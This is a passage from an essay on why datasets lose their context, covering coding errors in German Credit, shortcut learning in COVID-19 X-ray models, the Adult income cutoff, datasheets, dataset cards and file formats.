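Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, used this split to demonstrate statistical tests of whether a credit model is fair. They report that 109 of the 310 women defaulted (35.16%) and 191 of the 690 men (27.68%). Suppose the 310 were really 155 women and 155 single men. If the single men had 80 of the 109 defaults, the women's default rate would be 29 out of 155, or 19%. If the single men had only 30, it would be 51%. The data fit both cases, so they cannot show whether women in this group were better or worse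 risks than men. The study also found that the supposed women tended to be younger, owned homes less often and had spent less time in their jobs, as one might expect of a group with many single men.

Even with the right codes, the default rates would mislead anyone who took them for the bank's own. The sample has 300 bad loans and 700 good ones because whoever drew it deliberately oversampled bad loans. If 5% of the bank's loans had gone bad, each bad loan in the sample should count for about an eighth as much as a good one. The two default rates would then be about 6.2% and 4.5%, and the gap between them would shrink from 7.5 percentage points to 1.7. The data also leave out everyone the bank refused, so they contain no evidence about how the bank chose its borrowers.

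Hurlin and colleagues found that most of their models failed the fairness tests when sex was an input, and that most passed without it. The mathematics of the tests does not depend on what the codes mean, and they repeated the analysis on a second, larger dataset. But the German results compare borrowers who have code 2 with everyone else, so they cannot show whether a model is fair to women.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* first appeared in 2021, two years after Grömping's correction. The February 2024 revision still has 310 women and 690 men. Hurlin and colleagues published the final version in *Management Science* in January 2026, and its reference list includes the 1994 dataset but not the correction.

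Other papers do the same. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists sex as a protected attribute of German Credit, meaning one on which a model should not discriminate. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives the same count of 690 men and 310 women. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) tests AI-written programs on a version of the dataset with a plain "Sex" column, and cites European and German anti-discrimination law as the reason for choosing that attribute.

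Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, deleted values from three benchmarks to see how missing data affects fairness. This required datasets that were complete to begin with, and they describe German Credit as having no missing values. The dataset has no empty cells, but it does not record the sex of 310 borrowers.

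The reversed foreign-worker label is easier to correct. Suppose a model approves 70% of the borrowers labelled foreign and 85% of the others. A reader would conclude that the approval rate for foreigners is 15 points lower, when it is actually 15 points higher. Only the direction of the gap is wrong, so swapping the labels corrects it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) treats sex, age and foreign-worker status as protected attributes, and anyone who uses the 1994 foreign-worker labels for that purpose needs to swap them.

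Fabris and colleagues concede that the wrong labels need not matter to someone who only wants to benchmark a method, since the software receives the same numbers either way. A method for closing the gap between two groups can be tested on any two groups. That is true, but it would be equally true of groups split by telephone ownership, and researchers choose sex because they want to learn something about discrimination.

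Fabris and colleagues advise against using the 1994 version at all for research on explaining a model's decisions. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, study software that looks for the smallest change that would turn a refused application into an accepted one. Suppose a model has learned that code 4 in the checking-account column goes with repaid loans. With the 1994 table, the software would advise a refused applicant to have no checking account, whereas with the corrected table it would advise keeping at least 200 marks in one.

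The study, published in November 2026, cites the 1994 dataset. It measures how large the changes are and does not depend on their wording, but it compares "Male Single" borrowers with "Female / Non-Single" ones. If those labels come from the 1994 table, the men labelled "single" are married or widowed.

The correction leaves the German borrowers' ages unchanged, so researchers can easily avoid the problem by dividing the borrowers by age instead of sex, as *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) does.

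### COVID-19 X-rays and the source of the images

In 2020 many research groups tried to train models to recognise COVID-19 in chest images. Few hospitals had released images of infected patients, so the groups often combined COVID-19 images from one place with healthy or pneumonia images from another.

*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the papers that appeared between January and early October 2020. The search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed a first screening and 62 also passed a quality check. The reviewers concluded that none of the models in the 62 was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods, biased data or both.

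A common mistake was to use a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five as the examples of patients without COVID-19, while the patients with COVID-19 were adults. Training adjusts a model until its predictions match the labels, and the model can use any visible difference between the two sets of images to do this. A small child's chest looks very different from an adult's, so a model can get every answer right by distinguishing children from adults.

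Suppose a merged collection has 1,000 adults with COVID-19 and 1,000 children without it, and a model has learned the rule "adults have COVID-19".

| Where the model is used | Infected | Not infected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged collection | 1,000 adults | 1,000 children | 100% |
| Clinic for adults | 100 adults | 900 adults | 10% |

At the clinic, the model finds all 100 infected patients but also raises 900 false alarms. Testing the model on images set aside before training, the usual precaution in machine learning, doesn't reveal the problem, because those images come from the same two sources and the rule works on them too. This is a silent error, a plausible but wrong result with no sign of failure.

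Removing the children would not be enough. Hospitals differ in their machines, in the letters staff place on X-rays to mark left and right, and in whether patients stand or lie down. If 90% of the COVID-19 images come from one hospital and 90% of the other images come from a second, a model that recognises only the hospital will be right 90% of the time. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) tested models on images from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The models did much worse on these images, and the researchers found that the models had relied partly on markings outside the lungs.

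Merging also creates duplicates. Suppose one group combines collections A and B and publishes the result as C. A second group, unaware of where C came from, combines it with A. Every image from A is now in the data twice. If one copy is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well on images it has already seen. Roberts and colleagues called such collections "Frankenstein datasets".

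Columns for the patient's age and hospital would have exposed most of these problems before anyone trained a model, but would not always have solved them. If every COVID-19 image comes from one hospital and every other image from another, no analysis of those images can separate the effects of the disease from those of the hospital. The researchers would need new images from the same hospital of patients with and without COVID-19.

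The review is good evidence of what happens when many people combine data whose origins they have not checked. It covers only the first nine months of a rushed effort, so it does not assess medical imaging models in general or today's models.

### Adult and the age and purpose of the data

Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker took the Adult dataset from the March 1994 Current Population Survey, a survey of American households, and gave it to the UCI repository in 1996. They wanted a machine learning benchmark that used socially relevant data. The dataset covers 48,842 people, and the task is to use facts such as education, occupation and age to predict whether each person's income was above $50,000.

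Fabris and colleagues see little social use in predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and call the cutoff arbitrary. The cutoff is also high. Le Quy and colleagues report about three people below it for every one above, so a program that always answered "below" would be right for 75% of people. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) calculated that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 88th among Black Americans and the 89th among women, so the same program would be right for 89% of women.

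The choice of cutoff affects how unfair a model looks. The following invented figures describe a model that predicts everyone's income correctly.

| Cutoff | Men above it | Women above it | Gap in percentage points | Women's share divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 85% | 70% | 15 | 0.82 |
| $50,000 | 30% | 11% | 19 | 0.37 |
| $80,000 | 8% | 2% | 6 | 0.25 |

A common rule of thumb, borrowed from American employment guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The model passes at $20,000 and fails at the other two cutoffs. The gap in percentage points is smallest at $80,000, even though the ratio is lowest there. To predict high incomes for women as often as for men, the model would have to misclassify about 19 in every 100 women at the middle cutoff, but only about 6 at the highest.

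Ding and colleagues rebuilt the Adult dataset with the actual incomes, which the benchmark omits, and varied the income cutoff. They found that changing the cutoff changed both the size of the gaps between groups and the performance of methods for reducing them.

They also built new datasets from a larger census survey that covers every state and several recent years. When they trained a model in one state and used it in another, its accuracy and fairness changed in ways that were hard to predict, even if they had adjusted the model to be fair in the first state. The year mattered less, and when they tested models trained on 2014 data on later years, fairness held steadier than accuracy. A fairness result from Adult therefore applies to one cutoff in a national sample from one year, and a user has no good reason to expect the same result in, say, Texas.

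Researchers still use the old Adult benchmark. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* and Bhatti and colleagues both use it with the $50,000 income cutoff, although American prices have more than doubled since 1994. Cavus and Yardimci also use it, and their unadjusted models predicted high incomes for women only about a third as often as for men.

One method, which duplicates or drops training records near the model's dividing line, brought that ratio to between 0.92 and 1.12, inside the range they count as fair. But with the same method, the models correctly identified high-income women 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as high-income men, well outside that range. Researchers can't use Adult to check whether the trade-off would be as steep at $30,000, because the dataset records only whether each person's income was above $50,000.

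Much of the missing context was available because the Census Bureau had documented its survey well. Fabris and colleagues could trace every column back to the survey except "fnlwgt", whose exact meaning remains unclear. According to the survey's documentation, for example, the bureau recorded very large capital gains as $99,999 so that nobody could identify the people. A user who had only the benchmark might take those values for real amounts or typing errors.

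### Documentation debt

Programmers use the term technical debt for the repairs that a rushed job will need later. Bender and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to collections of training data that nobody documented at the start and that are now too large to document. They called this documentation debt. Fabris and colleagues extend the term to all the datasets that a research field uses, and divide the debt into opacity, where a dataset's documentation is poor, and sparsity, where the information exists but does not reach the people who need it.

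Until 2019, most users of the German Credit dataset could not readily find the correct codes for its variables. A
short search now turns them up, but the dataset's documentation is still scattered. The Adult dataset's documentation has been available but scattered all along.

Fabris and colleagues tried to reduce both parts of the debt. They wrote short descriptions of more than 200 datasets, with comments from 79 people who had made the data or knew them well. They also wrote full datasheets, which answer a fixed list of questions, for the three most popular datasets. Documenting the datasets after the fact took a great deal of work, and the studies of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many users of German Credit still have not seen this documentation.

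One reason may be that, as Fabris and colleagues point out, later researchers had a clear incentive to use the same datasets as influential early papers. A new method is easier to judge, and probably easier to publish, if it can be compared with older ones on the same data. A researcher who drops sex from German Credit gives up that comparison.

Errors also persist because people copy datasets, and correcting one page leaves earlier copies unchanged. UCI's page for the 1994 version still has the wrong codes for sex and foreign workers, and its description does not mention the corrected dataset. The software company SAS repeats the wrong marital status codes in its documentation. On DataHub, a site for sharing data, Hofmann's *German Credit data* (1994) directs readers to a copy on another site, OpenML, and gives UCI's 1994 page as the source.

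Copies can also make an error harder to find. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* used a file that somebody had already prepared and posted on Kaggle, a website for data competitions. *german credit from r*, a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has a "Gender" column in place of the combined code. It lists the first borrower, aged 67, as female and the second, aged 22, as male. This reverses the erroneous 1994 table, which made the first a single man and the second a woman. By the corrected table, the first was a married or widowed man and the sex of the second is unknown. A user of this copy could not work that out even with the corrected table, because the copy no longer includes the codes.

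Many of the COVID-19 papers took the children's X-rays from a copy on Kaggle and credited the collection to the person who had posted it, according to Roberts and colleagues. Readers who followed that credit would have found the copy, not the hospital study that explained who the patients were.

Corrections are also copied, but not always in full. rchallenge, an add-on for the statistical software R, adopted Grömping's changes in its *German Credit Data*. So did another R add-on, whose help page, *South German Credit Data*, dates from April 2026. UCI's corrected version warns that sex cannot be recovered from the combined column, and that the loan amounts are not real sums of money because they went through an unknown transformation. The help page omits the first warning and describes the amounts as German marks.

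## The view that documentation costs producers and benefits users

Walter Häußler presumably knew what code 2 meant when he analysed the German Credit loans in the late 1970s. Explaining it to others would have taken time and added nothing to his thesis. Nobody could have guessed that researchers would use the same loans forty years later to test computer programs for sex discrimination.

On this view, context goes unrecorded because producers would have to write it down, but it is users who need it. Producers remember how they collected their data, at least for a while, so they gain little from a written account. The users who would gain are strangers to them, and most arrive after the work is over.

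Suppose documenting a dataset takes its producer 10 hours and saves each later user 4 hours. With 30 users, the documentation saves 120 hours, but the producer gets none of that time back. Economists call a benefit to outsiders an externality, and they expect people to supply too little of whatever creates it.

The producer also doesn't know whether there will be 30 users or none. If only one dataset in 20 attracts 30 users and the others attract nobody, documenting all 20 takes 200 hours and saves users 120. Leaving data undocumented may then be reasonable even for society as a whole, unless the documentation would prevent mistakes that do far more harm than the loss of users' time, such as a wrong medical finding.

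Producers also have to guess which facts later users will need, because they cannot record everything that might matter. DHIS2's option to discard zeros made sense for people who wanted totals, and did harm only when researchers wanted averages.

This explanation covers only context that producers never wrote down. It doesn't account for the mistaken kidnapping trend in Nigeria, for example, because GDELT's creators had already published a codebook and several warnings.

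### Evidence from practitioners

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 people who were building AI systems for fields such as health, farming and wildlife conservation. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East or West Africa. The interviews, held between May and July 2020, covered where the data came from, how people judged its quality and what work their organisations rewarded.

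The researchers, who worked at Google, then searched the transcripts for "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further trouble later in a project. They found that 92% of interviewees had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a single project.

Poor documentation had set off a cascade for 11 of the interviewees (20.8%), making it the least common of the four causes in the study. The most common was messy conditions in the physical world, such as wind moving a traffic camera (54.7%), followed by too little knowledge of the subject (43.4%) and conflicting rewards (32.1%). So better documentation alone would not have prevented most of the trouble these people described.

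The cases that did involve missing documentation could have serious consequences. A medical robotics team lost four months of data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the data's layout without understanding its context. Someone working on clean energy had to guess what the timestamps in power plant records meant, and matched the records with satellite data from the wrong times.

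In another project, a note of when the team stopped for lunch later helped to diagnose a fault and saved a large part of a dataset from the Nordic seas. The note must have taken seconds to write. But the team members planned to use the data themselves and were unlikely to get another chance to collect them, so they had good reason to be careful. The cost view predicts good notes in this situation.

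The findings on rewards may support the cost view better than the findings on documentation do. Interviewees said that new models led to publications and jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and earned little credit. The founder of a health start-up described a community health worker in India who had once collected good data but lost interest because the monthly salary didn't depend on data quality. These are interviewees' own accounts, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, so the percentages don't show how common such problems are in AI generally.

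In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to fill in a 15-page form with 51 questions about a dataset each of them chose, and interviewed them before and after. One participant said, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

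Several participants resisted the questions about misuse. Five gave some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks nobody should use the dataset for, and others mentioned only what company policy or regulations already prohibited. One said they could not predict the future. Another objected to speculating about harm because people could abuse any data. They wanted to list approved uses instead. A third thought even listing past uses might make them less open to new ones.

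A producer can describe a dataset's fault without foreseeing every mistake it might cause, though the participant who could not predict the future had a point. Schrodt warned that GDELT was unreliable for comparisons over time, and he did not need to foresee an article about Nigerian kidnappings to do so. Heger and colleagues found that participants mostly wanted to know whether they had permission to use a dataset, and thought less about whether they should.

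The interviews also weaken the assumption that producers gain nothing from documentation. Participants said it would help new colleagues and reduce interruptions, because people often glanced at a wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask about the data. One team had started its own simple datasheets after a colleague built a model on data whose origin nobody had recorded. However, these gains within a team mostly encourage producers to write for colleagues, who already know the jargon.

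This view also assumes that the producer knows the context. In this company, some people collected data and others cleaned or combined them, and each knew only part of the history. Participants who worked with finished datasets often could not say how somebody else had gathered the data. Most left those answers blank or wrote that they were unsure, and only one asked a colleague for help. For them, the work of documentation included finding out the answers.

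### Datasheets, data statements and data cards

The usual remedy is to give every producer the same questions, so that producers don't have to guess what users they have never met might want to know. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) took the idea from electronics, where even a simple component comes with a sheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The questions fall into seven groups. The table gives a shortened question from each, with invented answers for the clinic whose weekly cases were 40, 42, 0, 85 and 41. The question counts for each group come from the version that Heger and colleagues used.

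| Group | Questions | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 3 | Why did you create the dataset? | To help the district health office order medicine. |
| Composition | 16 | What errors does it contain? | The 0 in week 3 is not a count. The clinic was closed, and the 85 covers both weeks. |
| Collection process | 11 | How did you collect the data? | A nurse counts the cases in the paper register every Friday. |
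| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | 3 | What did you do to the data afterwards? | The software enters 0 for any week without a report. |
| Uses | 5 | What should people not use it for? | Detecting outbreaks, because the week after a closure can look like one. |
| Distribution | 6 | Who may have the data, and on what terms? | Researchers may have the weekly totals but not the register. |
| Maintenance | 7 | Will you update the dataset? | Yes, every Monday. Late reports can change the previous eight weeks. |

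The answer about errors settles a question that no analysis of the five numbers could. But someone has to remember the closure to write it down, so Gebru and colleagues recommend that producers read all the questions before they collect any data, and answer each group when they reach the stage it covers. A nurse who had read the questions in week 1 would be more likely to make a note in week 3.

Gebru and colleagues also want the questions to make producers think, and perhaps change how they collect the data, so they oppose automating the answers and worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no. They do not claim that a datasheet proves its answers are true.

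Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements in 2018 for documenting collections of language. Heger and colleagues explain that these statements include details such as who the speakers are and which variety of a language they use, so that users can judge how far a result applies. For example, a catalogue might list a collection as "English", while its data statement describes messages from students in Lagos who mix English with Nigerian Pidgin.

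*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) offers a template that combines free text with fixed choices. The producer enters the collection dates as months and years, and picks the update frequency from a list that runs from "hourly" to "static". Fixed choices are quick to fill in and easy to compare across datasets, but they leave out whatever the list doesn't cover. The clinic could truthfully choose "weekly" without mentioning that one of its weekly periods lasted two weeks.

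All these formats rely on users reading the answers. An experiment by Boyd suggests that some do, because people with a datasheet raised ethical problems earlier and more often than people without one.

### What producers write

Hugging Face gives producers a template called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets found there in March 2023. Of these, 58.2% had a card file, but nearly half of those files were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any text.

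The datasets with text in their cards received 95.0% of all downloads. On average, each had more than 40 times as many downloads as a dataset without such text. This may be because documentation attracts users, because producers write more when they expect users, or because well-known organisations have both more users and more staff. All three explanations are consistent with the cost view, but only the first gives producers a selfish reason to write documentation.

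Yang and colleagues looked for evidence that documentation attracts users. They trained a language model to predict a dataset's downloads from the text of its card, then removed the usage section from cards that had one. Predicted downloads fell by 1.85%. This shows that usage sections are associated with popularity, but not that adding one would attract users, because the experiment changed only the text given to the model and not the published cards.

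Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had all five sections of the template filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. But even in the top 100, only 2.1% of the text was in the section on social impact, bias and other limitations, while descriptions of the data and their structure took up about 70%.

The effort of writing does not fully explain those 21 words. These producers had already written long cards, and the limitations sections that did exist averaged only 98 words. Hugging Face's user research, which Yang and colleagues cite, found that people considered limitations the hardest part to write. Perhaps the producers did not know the limitations, could not put them into words, or preferred not to advertise them.

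*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) counted 1,028,533 public datasets created on the site by 2 September 2026, of which 71.1% had a card file. That share has risen from 58.2%, but the site has grown so much that the number of datasets without a file has also risen, from about 10,000 to nearly 300,000. The researchers did not check whether the files had any content. If the same share of files were empty as in 2023, about 38% of the datasets would have a card with text.

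Other recent counts suggest that the cards still have large gaps:

- Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, of which 3.47% described the source of the data and 6.81% had a section on bias and limitations.
- *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 3,338 datasets in the supply chains of published AI models and applications, and found no card file for 34.7% of them.
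- *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) found a creation date and a download count for every one of 554,300 datasets, but a stated task for 12.9% and a stated language for 10.2%.

The last count fits this view well, since the site records creation dates and downloads automatically. The figure for language overstates how much producers leave out, though, because many collections of images or measurements contain no language.

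Documentation depends heavily on the form that producers have to fill in, as a comparison of four sites shows. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked the pages of 25 popular datasets on each site.

| Information on the page | Hugging Face | Kaggle | OpenML | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence and terms of use | 48% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
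| Missing values | 0% | 12% | 100% | 88% |
| Collection dates | 4% | 48% | 12% | 12% |
| Uses to avoid | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rondina and colleagues attribute differences such as the one for licences to the sites' own forms. Information was usually present if the site had a field for it, and often missing altogether if not. They checked only whether information was present, so a page with a wrong description would have scored as well as one with a correct description.

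The effort of documentation does not easily explain why collection dates are so often missing. A producer normally knows when the data were collected and could record the dates in a few seconds, and almost any user might need them. Yet only 19% of the 100 pages gave the dates. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 602 papers that introduce machine learning datasets. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, while fewer than 25% gave the collection period.

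In these papers, authors usually supplied the harder item, a discussion of limitations. Reviewers at machine learning conferences often look for one, and probably few ask about dates. The contrast with the cards suggests that people can write about limitations when somebody expects it, although creators of widely used datasets may be unusually careful. Most of the figures for papers come from an AI model's reading of the text, which no person checked.

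### Good documentation of a collection, unreliable labels in one language

Even a complete document can mislead if it describes a whole collection and the user needs only one part. In *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026) examined datasets used to train or test how AI models handle hate speech, dangerous requests and other harmful content. Many of these datasets cover a dozen or more languages. The researchers separated out 25 Hausa, Swahili and French parts and checked each against the dataset's paper and released files.

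One of the collections, XTREMESPEECH, contains hateful passages from several countries. Local fact-checkers recruited for the project labelled the passages, and the dataset has a full published data statement. But the labellers' agreement on the Kenyan passages was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement scores of this kind are usually calculated as

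κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The labellers had to decide whether a passage was derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. If they used the three labels equally often, two people guessing at random would agree on a third of the passages. An agreement score of 0.13 would then mean that the labellers agreed on about 42%. A model trained on those labels would learn distinctions that the labellers mostly did not share. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the low agreement comes more from the categories, which were meant for comparing countries, than from the people who applied them.

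The creators of XTREMESPEECH reported and discussed the low score, so a careful reader could find it, but a developer who checked only that the collection had a data statement would miss it. An average can also hide low agreement in one language. For example, if a collection has 6,000 passages in one language and 3,000 in another, both with agreement of 0.7, and 1,000 in a third with agreement of 0.13, the average weighted by size is 0.64.

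Only six of the 25 parts came with an agreement score for that language. For another collection, UbuntuGuard, the creators set a minimum translation-quality score of 70. The Swahili translations of its policy texts scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but the creators released both in a collection presented as covering ten African languages.

The missing scores partly support the view that documentation burdens producers, because measuring agreement takes more work than describing what one has already done. At least two people must label the same passages in every language. Labelling abusive text is also hard on the labellers, and Onuoha and colleagues report at least one case in which a dataset's creators limited repeated labelling to protect them. They accept this reason but point out that the languages with the fewest available labellers end up with the least-checked data. Their own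 audit had a similar weakness, since only one person rated each part, though the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

### Rote answers, old documents and small producers

A common objection to documentation forms with set questions is that people will fill them in without thinking. Heger and colleagues analysed 11 completed forms, and only one had consistently detailed answers. Many participants answered the opening question and ignored the request for details that followed. One participant said it would be easy to write a line for each answer and still be okay.

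Proponents can reply that this was a poor test of datasheets, and Heger and colleagues say they did not intend it as one. Participants received every question at once, in a Word document, usually long after data collection had begun. Gebru and colleagues had recommended dropping questions that don't apply and answering the rest while creating the dataset. Still, an engineer with a deadline seems more likely to work under the conditions of the exercise than under the ideal ones.

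Many participants wanted software to answer as much as possible. Arda and colleagues tested this by having an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 102 dataset papers and fill in 30 fields for each in Croissant, a machine-readable format for dataset descriptions. People who checked the results against the papers rated 83.4% of the answers fully correct. But for 27.7% of the fields, the paper did not contain the information, so the right answer was to leave the field blank. Such software saves the effort of copying context between documents, but someone still has to record that context first.

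Automation also removes the pause for thought that Gebru and colleagues wanted. As a compromise, software could fill in sizes, formats and dates, and leave people the few questions that need judgement. Another weakness of datasheets is that nobody has to check the answers. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding automated measures of quality, which could help with this.

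Documents also go out of date. Ten of the 14 participants in Heger and colleagues' study had chosen data that kept arriving, and some did not know how to answer questions such as how many records there were. One participant said they would have little confidence in a two-year-old datasheet. Several trusted the code that produced the dataset more than any description, because the code had to be current to work.

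Gebru and colleagues respond that each new version of a dataset should come with an updated datasheet. Code can help, but it records what happened to the data and seldom why. Anyone reading the clinic's software could see that it replaces a missing report with 0, but not that the clinic had closed for a holiday.

The burden is heaviest for small producers. A company can assign someone to write documentation, but a volunteer or a village clinic has to take the time from other work, which for a clinic can mean less time with patients. One of Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees made this point about doctors who enter data for AI projects.

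Dataset cards on Hugging Face show signs of this burden. *No Language Data Left Behind* (2025) found all five recommended sections in 18.41% of cards for English datasets, but in only 7.67% for Chinese, 2.46% for Korean and 1.64% for Japanese. Individuals and community groups had contributed most of the datasets in the three Asian languages, including 79.2% of the Korean ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of producers' size, because language and local habits also differ.

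A short form for small or private datasets and a longer one for those with many users would reduce the burden on producers. Several participants in Heger and colleagues' study wanted fewer questions for data that would stay inside the company. But producers can't always tell in advance which datasets will spread. The widely used German Credit data, for example, began as material for one doctoral thesis.

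Proponents also want to change what producers gain. Sambasivan and colleagues propose that employers count documentation towards promotion, that the people who collect data share in publications, and that conferences make authors disclose where their data came from. Citations are another possible reward, and giving them takes users almost no effort. But datasets earn citations by being used, whether or not the documentation is any good, and researchers still cite the 1994 version of German Credit. Citations can also go to the wrong person, as when COVID-19 researchers credited the children's X-rays to whoever had posted a copy on Kaggle.

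Requirements are more direct. A journal can refuse to publish a paper until the data have a datasheet, and a funder can withhold part of a grant. According to Arda and colleagues, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, made a Croissant file with details such as collection methods and limitations compulsory for dataset submissions in 2026. In a survey after the 2025 conference, 16% of dataset authors had reported difficulty submitting, mainly with hosting the data and producing the Croissant file. This work is a real burden, but most authors apparently managed it.

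The European Union's AI Act imposes a much broader requirement. Since August 2025, it has required companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine those that do not. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than five million cards, discussions and records of changes on Hugging Face for mentions of the Act, and found only about 1,500. Statements about compliance mostly concerned who was responsible for it, and seldom explained how anyone had achieved it. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because providers can comply without naming the Act and its duties concern models more than datasets, but it suggests that people can respond to a legal requirement with a one-sentence disclaimer as easily as they can answer a datasheet with "yes".

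## The view that file formats and copying lose the context

A second explanation for missing context is that producers write it down, but in a paper, an email or a web page instead of the data file. People then share the file without that documentation, so better rewards for writing it would not help the users who never receive it. Each export, merge or upload can also lose more of the context.

This view explains some cases of missing context that the effort of writing documentation cannot. The Census Bureau had already described the survey behind the Adult dataset, and a hospital study had described who the children in the X-rays were, but many researchers worked from copies that came without these descriptions. The view doesn't explain cases where nobody wrote the context down.

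### What four formats can carry

A CSV (comma-separated values) file is plain text. The clinic's table would start with the line "week,cases", followed by "1,40" for the first week. The first line can name the columns, but the format has no set place to explain the names, or to record who counted the cases and whether a 0 is a real count. The file also doesn't specify whether a column contains numbers, dates or text, so each program that opens it has to infer the type, and may shorten patient number 00417 to 417. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) found that the descriptions data-sharing sites generate from uploaded files sometimes wrongly label ID numbers as text.

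| Format | What it can hold besides the values | What usually survives conversion to CSV |
|---|---|---|
| CSV | Column names | Everything, since there is nothing else to lose |
| Spreadsheet | Comments on cells, colours, formulas, extra sheets of notes | The values on one sheet |
| netCDF, a format for scientific measurements | A header with each variable's units, description and missing-value code, and the file's processing history | The values and variable names |
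| Database | Column types, rules for valid values, links to tables of codes | The values in one table or search result |

If the nurse keeps the weekly counts in a spreadsheet, she can attach the comment "closed for the holiday, see week 4" to the 0 in week 3. Saving the sheet as CSV keeps the 0 but drops the comment. People convert to CSV anyway because almost every program can read it.

Even when a format has room for context, as netCDF does in its header, people can leave it nearly empty. Headers are most reliable where a machine fills them in, as hospital scanners do when they store their settings with each image. Even these settings can get lost when a file is converted. Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, converted 100 chest scans from the scanners' format to a simpler one that researchers prefer. They kept the scanner settings, except for 66 fields that could have identified patients,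 in a separate file beside each scan. Someone copying the images could easily miss that file.

### Merged collections

Merging two files can destroy context even when both have good codebooks. If a blank means "no cases" at one clinic and "no report" at another, the merged column contains both kinds of blank, and neither codebook applies to the whole column. A column naming the source clinic would distinguish the blanks, but whoever merges the files has to think to add it.

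Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, gathered 564,885 three-dimensional medical scans from 1,034 public datasets and found 118,487 pairs of duplicates. Removing the extra copies left 524,250 scans, or 7.2% fewer.

The copies had often passed through several collections. A set of liver scans called LiTS, for example, went into two larger collections, CT-ORG and AbdomenCT-1K, and both later went into a third, AbdomenAtlas 1.1. A researcher couldn't tell from the names that AbdomenCT-1K and CT-ORG share scans, and might train a model on the first and test it on the second.

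The real number of duplicates is probably higher. Kirchhoff and colleagues' main method reduces each scan to a coarse pattern of light and dark and looks for patterns that nearly match. They visually inspected 4,000 pairs that this method had not flagged and found that 974 were duplicates. Each pair consisted of a scan and its closest match, so the rate does not apply to scans in general. A match also doesn't show which dataset copied from which.

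The study lists 12 earlier collections and rates the provenance of ten as "limited". The other two record each scan's source in its file name, so the record is lost if someone renames the files. The people who assembled these collections must have known at the time which datasets they were downloading, so the context existed but did not reach users, as this view predicts. But passing it on would also have taken work that mainly benefits other people, and the collections fit almost as well with the view that people skip documentation for that reason.

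Some datasets have been passed on so many times that nobody can trace them. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) describes a paper in *Scientific Reports* on a model trained to predict strokes from pictures found on Kaggle. Many of the pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that is not a stroke, and some came from another research paper. The journal retracted the article in June 2026, partly because nobody could verify the dataset through its original source. It has since retracted two more papers over flagged datasets.

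*Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) studied copies of medical images on Kaggle and Hugging Face and concluded that the way these sites are run fails to uphold good practice in sharing and documenting data.

### A machine-readable record for the clinic

The usual remedy is machine-readable metadata, which puts context into fixed fields that software can check and act on without interpreting prose. The clinic's table of weekly cases (40, 42, 0, 85 and 41) illustrates how this works. Suppose the clinic was closed in week 3, the reporting software entered the 0, and the 85 covers weeks 3 and 4.

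The first step is to define the columns. The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) is a family of standards begun in 1995 to make social survey codebooks machine-readable. A DDI record can give each variable's definition, valid values and missing-value codes.

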